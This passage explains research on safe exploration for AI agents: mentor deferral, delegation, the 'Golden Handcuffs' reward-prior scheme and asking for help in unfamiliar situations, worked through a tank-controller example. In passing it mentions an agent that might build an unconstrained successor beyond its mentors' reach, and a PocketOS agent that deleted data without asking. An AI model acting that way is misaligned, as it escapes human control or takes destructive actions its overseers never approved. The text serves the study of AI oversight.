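Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which either takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs or lets its mentor act. Its beliefs cover every computable environment, as AIXI's do, and a range of policies the mentor might be following.

Before each step, Mentee calculates how much it expects to learn by letting the mentor act for the next m steps, for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on. This expected information gain, G, is the average amount by which its probabilities would shift, measured in bits. The chance that Mentee defers to the mentor is the sum, over all m, of

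1/(m(m + 1)) × the average of min(1, ηG/m) over the last m steps

where η sets how readily it defers. The weights 1/(m(m + 1)) add up to 1, so the total is always a valid probability. With η = 0.1, a steady expected gain of 2 bits from a single step adds 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percentage points. Averaging over the last m steps keeps the chance up for a while once a long stretch of mentoring looks worthwhile, so the mentor sometimes gets to finish it.

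An agent learns less each time it repeats an action. If a lever gives a reward with an unknown fixed probability, the agent learns roughly a tenth as much from the 100th pull as from the 10th. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of Mentee deferring to the mentor shrinks to zero, because Mentee starts with only a finite amount to learn. By then it accurately predicts the reward it would get by following the mentor, so if its own plan kept producing less, it would notice and change the plan. In the limit, its expected future reward is therefore at least as high as the mentor's.

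The guarantee stops at doing at least as well as the mentor, because an agent guaranteed to match the best possible policy would again end up destroyed or incapacitated. Cohen and colleagues know of no intermediate guarantee that holds in every computable environment. Mentee may still do better than its mentor. In their grid test, the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise wandered at random. Mentee deferred to it on 6.7% of steps and earned more reward than it did.

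The guarantee compares Mentee with the mentor from Mentee's present position, so Mentee can satisfy it even when already in a trap. Cohen and colleagues say that only the exploration is safe. When Mentee acts on its own, it maximizes expected reward, and a mistaken belief can lead it somewhere the mentor would never have gone.

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proves a stronger guarantee from stronger assumptions. The agent takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis it still considers, its advisor would sometimes take that action too. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small fixed chance of taking the best long-term action in every state. The agent then performs nearly as well as the best possible policy would from the start, even if the advisor is usually mediocre. According to the bounds, if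 the agent looks 10,000 times as far ahead, the total number of delegations grows about tenfold and the average shortfall per step shrinks to about a tenth. The proof covers only a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, try to make the agent safe even when it acts for itself. They start from AIXI and change its beliefs about rewards. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward could be as low as −L, where L is a large number. It learns from experience that familiar behaviour keeps earning between 0 and 1, but it has no such evidence about a scheme that nobody has tried. Like an employee whose pay is too good to risk, it could lose far more from the scheme than it could gain.

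Suppose L is 1,000 and familiar behaviour earns 0.8 per step. A new scheme would earn 1 per step forever if it worked, but the agent assigns probability p to it earning −1,000 per step forever. The scheme would earn 1 − 1,001p per step on average, which is less than 0.8 if p is above about 1 in 5,000.

This belief could keep the agent stuck in the first tolerable routine it finds, as a dogmatic prior can do to AIXI, so Ebtekar and Cohen add one or more mentors. At each step t when no mentor is already in charge, the agent does the following.

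1. It calculates the highest average future reward it can expect from any plan, with later rewards counting for less. If the result is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action.
2. Whatever the result, with probability t^(−1/3) it picks a mentor at random and lets that mentor act for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps.
3. If neither rule has called a mentor, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

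With L = 1,000, the first rule applies when every plan carries at least a 0.2% chance of a reward of −1,000 forever, even if the agent otherwise expects the maximum reward. The second rule replaces ordinary random exploration by handing control to a randomly chosen mentor at random times. The mentor then decides what to do.

The capability theorem assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true world and that real rewards are never negative. Under these assumptions, the agent almost always expects at least about as much future reward as any of its mentors would earn from the same position. The number of exceptions in the first T steps grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), so their share of all steps shrinks toward zero.

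The share of steps on which the agent calls its mentors also falls toward zero, but very slowly. With γ = 0.99, by the millionth step a mentor's turn lasts about 230 steps, and the agent acts on its own for only about 100 steps between turns. A mentor is therefore still in charge about 70% of the time after a million steps, which would take the tank controller a century. The share falls to about 4% only after a trillion steps.

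The safety theorem concerns events that a program can recognize, such as the pressure in a tank passing a certain level. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes a given event. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent never causes the event while acting for itself before a mentor has.

1. The agent considers every world that a program could simulate. One of them matches everything it has seen so far but pays −L forever once the event happens.
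2. If the event is simple to recognize, this world is simple to describe, so the agent gives it a probability of at least about 2^(−K), up to a constant factor.
3. Since the event has never happened, no observation counts against this world.
4. If L is large enough, the possibility of −L pulls the expected reward from causing the event down to −1 or below. The agent acts for itself only when it has a plan worth more than −1, so it chooses that plan instead.

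This reverses the cliff argument, because the agent now avoids jumping in case hell follows. If a simple event happens for the first time and the agent didn't cause it, a mentor immediately takes over and can shut the agent down.

In the tank example, it takes about 10 bits to single out one of 1,000 valve settings, so an L of about 1,000 times the constant factor would keep the controller away from every setting the operators have never used. This includes the fatal setting and any harmless one that would pump better. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it may be unable to reach outcomes that require superhuman performance.

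More complicated harms need a much larger L, because each extra bit of description doubles L. A larger L also weakens the capability theorem, whose bound grows with the square of L. At L = 1,000, the bound rules nothing out until the agent has taken more than 10²⁰ steps, although the agent might learn much faster than the bound guarantees.

Nobody can run the agent as defined, because its beliefs are not computable, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. They also point out that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

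### Asking about unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* uses a simpler test than beliefs about whole worlds: whether the present situation resembles an earlier one. At each of T steps, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these chances is the probability of surviving all T steps. The agent never observes the chances and learns only by asking. As T grows, the agent's probability of surviving all T steps should approach the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks should approach zero.

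For this to work, the mentor's answers have to carry over between similar situations:

change in risk from reusing an earlier answer ≤ c × distance between the two situations

for some constant c. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a doctor reading X-rays. A spot of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm usually carry a similar risk of cancer, so advice about one is good advice about the other. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a good description of the situation would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent does not need to know c or the description itself, but it must be able to measure how far the present situation is from earlier ones.

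This condition is not enough by itself. The 2024 paper proves that if the mentor's rule can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Suppose the possible situations form a line with 10,000 sections, and the right choice between two actions in one section reveals nothing about the next. With c = 1, the wrong action has an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. An agent that faces a million random situations and asks 1,000 times gets answers for at most a tenth of the sections. It guesses in the others and is wrong half the time, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

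The positive results therefore also assume that the mentor's rule belongs to a known family of rules that is simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes are harmless. The agent then works in three steps.

1. An ordinary learning algorithm predicts what the mentor would do.
2. The agent looks up the most similar situation in which it asked because the case was unfamiliar and the mentor chose that same action. If even that one is too far away, it asks again and does what the mentor does.
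3. Otherwise it takes the predicted action. It also asks at random now and then, to improve the predictions.

The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the questions about unfamiliar situations limit the harm from each one. The randomness takes up the mentor's time but does not expose anyone to an untested action.

The number of requests depends heavily on n, the number of measurements needed to describe a situation. Over T decisions, it grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) in the 2024 paper, and Plaut and colleagues later lowered this to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). If we ignore constant and logarithmic factors, an agent that makes a million decisions about situations with one measurement asks on about 10% of them under the first formula and 3% under the second. With ten measurements, the second formula gives 53%, and the share falls to 5% only after about 4 × 10²⁸ decisions. Plaut and colleagues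 suggest that a set of recorded examples at the start could reduce requests considerably, because the agent would no longer have to ask about every kind of situation.

### When there is nobody to ask

As companies deploy more agents, they may not be able to give each one a human supervisor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that has no mentor but can abstain. Abstaining always earns 0 and teaches the agent nothing. When the agent acts, it follows an existing policy that works in familiar situations. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, though the reward changes only at a limited rate as situations become less familiar.

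Some caution is provably necessary. If extreme situations are common enough for the average distance from the familiar to be infinite, an agent that always acts on its first step can have an infinite expected loss. Ordinary algorithms that begin by trying every option once always act on their first step.

But even a cautious agent has no safe way to explore when every situation is far from the familiar. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, each at a distance of 1,000 from anything familiar. In one world acting always earns 1, and in another it always loses 999. An agent that never acts misses out on 1,000 in the first world, while an agent that acts even once loses 999 in the second. The agent cannot find out which world it is in without acting, so no strategy can guarantee a small average shortfall in both. On this measure, a thousand missed gains are about as bad as one disaster. But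 if the disaster is irreversible and the missed gains are tolerable, the agent should always abstain, as Liaw and Plaut also conclude.

The algorithm handles cases between these extremes. It draws a boundary around the familiar situations at a distance of ln T, which is about 9 for T = 10,000 decisions, and always abstains beyond it. It divides the region inside into small cells and acts in each cell until the evidence shows that acting there does harm. If situations arrive independently from one fixed distribution, the average shortfall shrinks to zero.

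Inside the boundary, the agent still learns by making mistakes. Each loss stays small only because there is a limit on how fast rewards can change, so the method would not protect a tank that bursts without warning at one setting among many harmless ones. Abstaining also has to be safe, which it is when a program that reads X-rays leaves a case to a doctor, but not when a car on a motorway stops making decisions.

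### The tank with a mentor

When the tank's operators make every decision, their slips carry a yearly risk of about 1%. If a controller instead asks them in 5% of its decisions and otherwise repeats settings it has already seen them use safely, the operators make only 500 of the year's 10,000 choices, and the risk falls to about 0.05%. Over a century, the risk is about 5%, compared with 63% if the operators make every decision.

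The controller can also pump better than its mentors. In the five-group example, the operators choose from the group that scores 100 only 1% of the time, but 500 choices have a 99% chance of including at least one setting from that group. The controller could then use that setting whenever it doesn't ask a mentor, and average about 98. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages 86, with a worst-case risk of 9.5% a year.

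However, this comparison assumes that a setting that was safe once stays safe no matter how often the controller uses it. Suppose the top settings wear the tank slightly each time. The controller would use them about 95 times as often as the operators do, and the quantilizer at most 10 times as often. Golden Handcuffs offers some protection, because "the same setting 100 times in a row" is itself a simple event that the operators may never have caused.

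The controller needs to ask the operators for help more often when it takes more measurements to describe the tank's condition. With one measurement, the formula from Plaut and colleagues gives about 32,000 requests over a century and a 3% risk of a burst from the operators' slips. With ten, it gives about 530,000 requests and a 41% risk. The total number of requests keeps growing, so a burst is still certain eventually if the operators' rate of slips stays fixed.

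### Mentors who err, tire or have no answer

An agent that asks for help only in unfamiliar situations sends its mentor the cases in which people are most likely to make mistakes. Suppose the operators make mistakes 20 times as often in those cases, or once in 50,000 choices. The controller's 500 requests would then carry a risk of about 1% a year. If the operators made every decision, they would face the easy cases too, and the total risk would be about 2%. Asking only in unfamiliar situations would therefore halve the risk instead of cutting it to a twentieth.

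The theorems about asking for help assume the mentor's policy is fixed, but people's skill changes with how much they use it. Five hundred requests a year is fewer than two a day, so operators who no longer run the tank may gradually lose the habits that kept them away from the fatal setting. The Golden Handcuffs schedule could instead keep the operators in charge most of the time for a century, long enough to make them tired and careless.

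The mentor in these models also answers immediately. The tank controller makes a decision about every 53 minutes, so it could wait for an operator to reach the control room as long as the current setting is safe in the meantime, but a self-driving car may have less than a second to get an answer.

An agent must also notice that it needs help. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent measures the distance between situations perfectly, and they describe detecting unfamiliar inputs as a major open problem. The agent at PocketOS guessed what its deletion would affect and never asked. A tank controller could easily check whether it had used a setting before, but it might not notice that corrosion had thinned the tank wall since then.

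Finally, the mentor may not know a safe action. Ebtekar and Cohen note that their mentors must be safe even in states that another policy has led to. An operator who takes over halfway through a pressure release may find that every available setting is dangerous. A guarantee that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor then offers little protection, because the agent can meet it and still burst the tank. The 2024 paper suggests that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.
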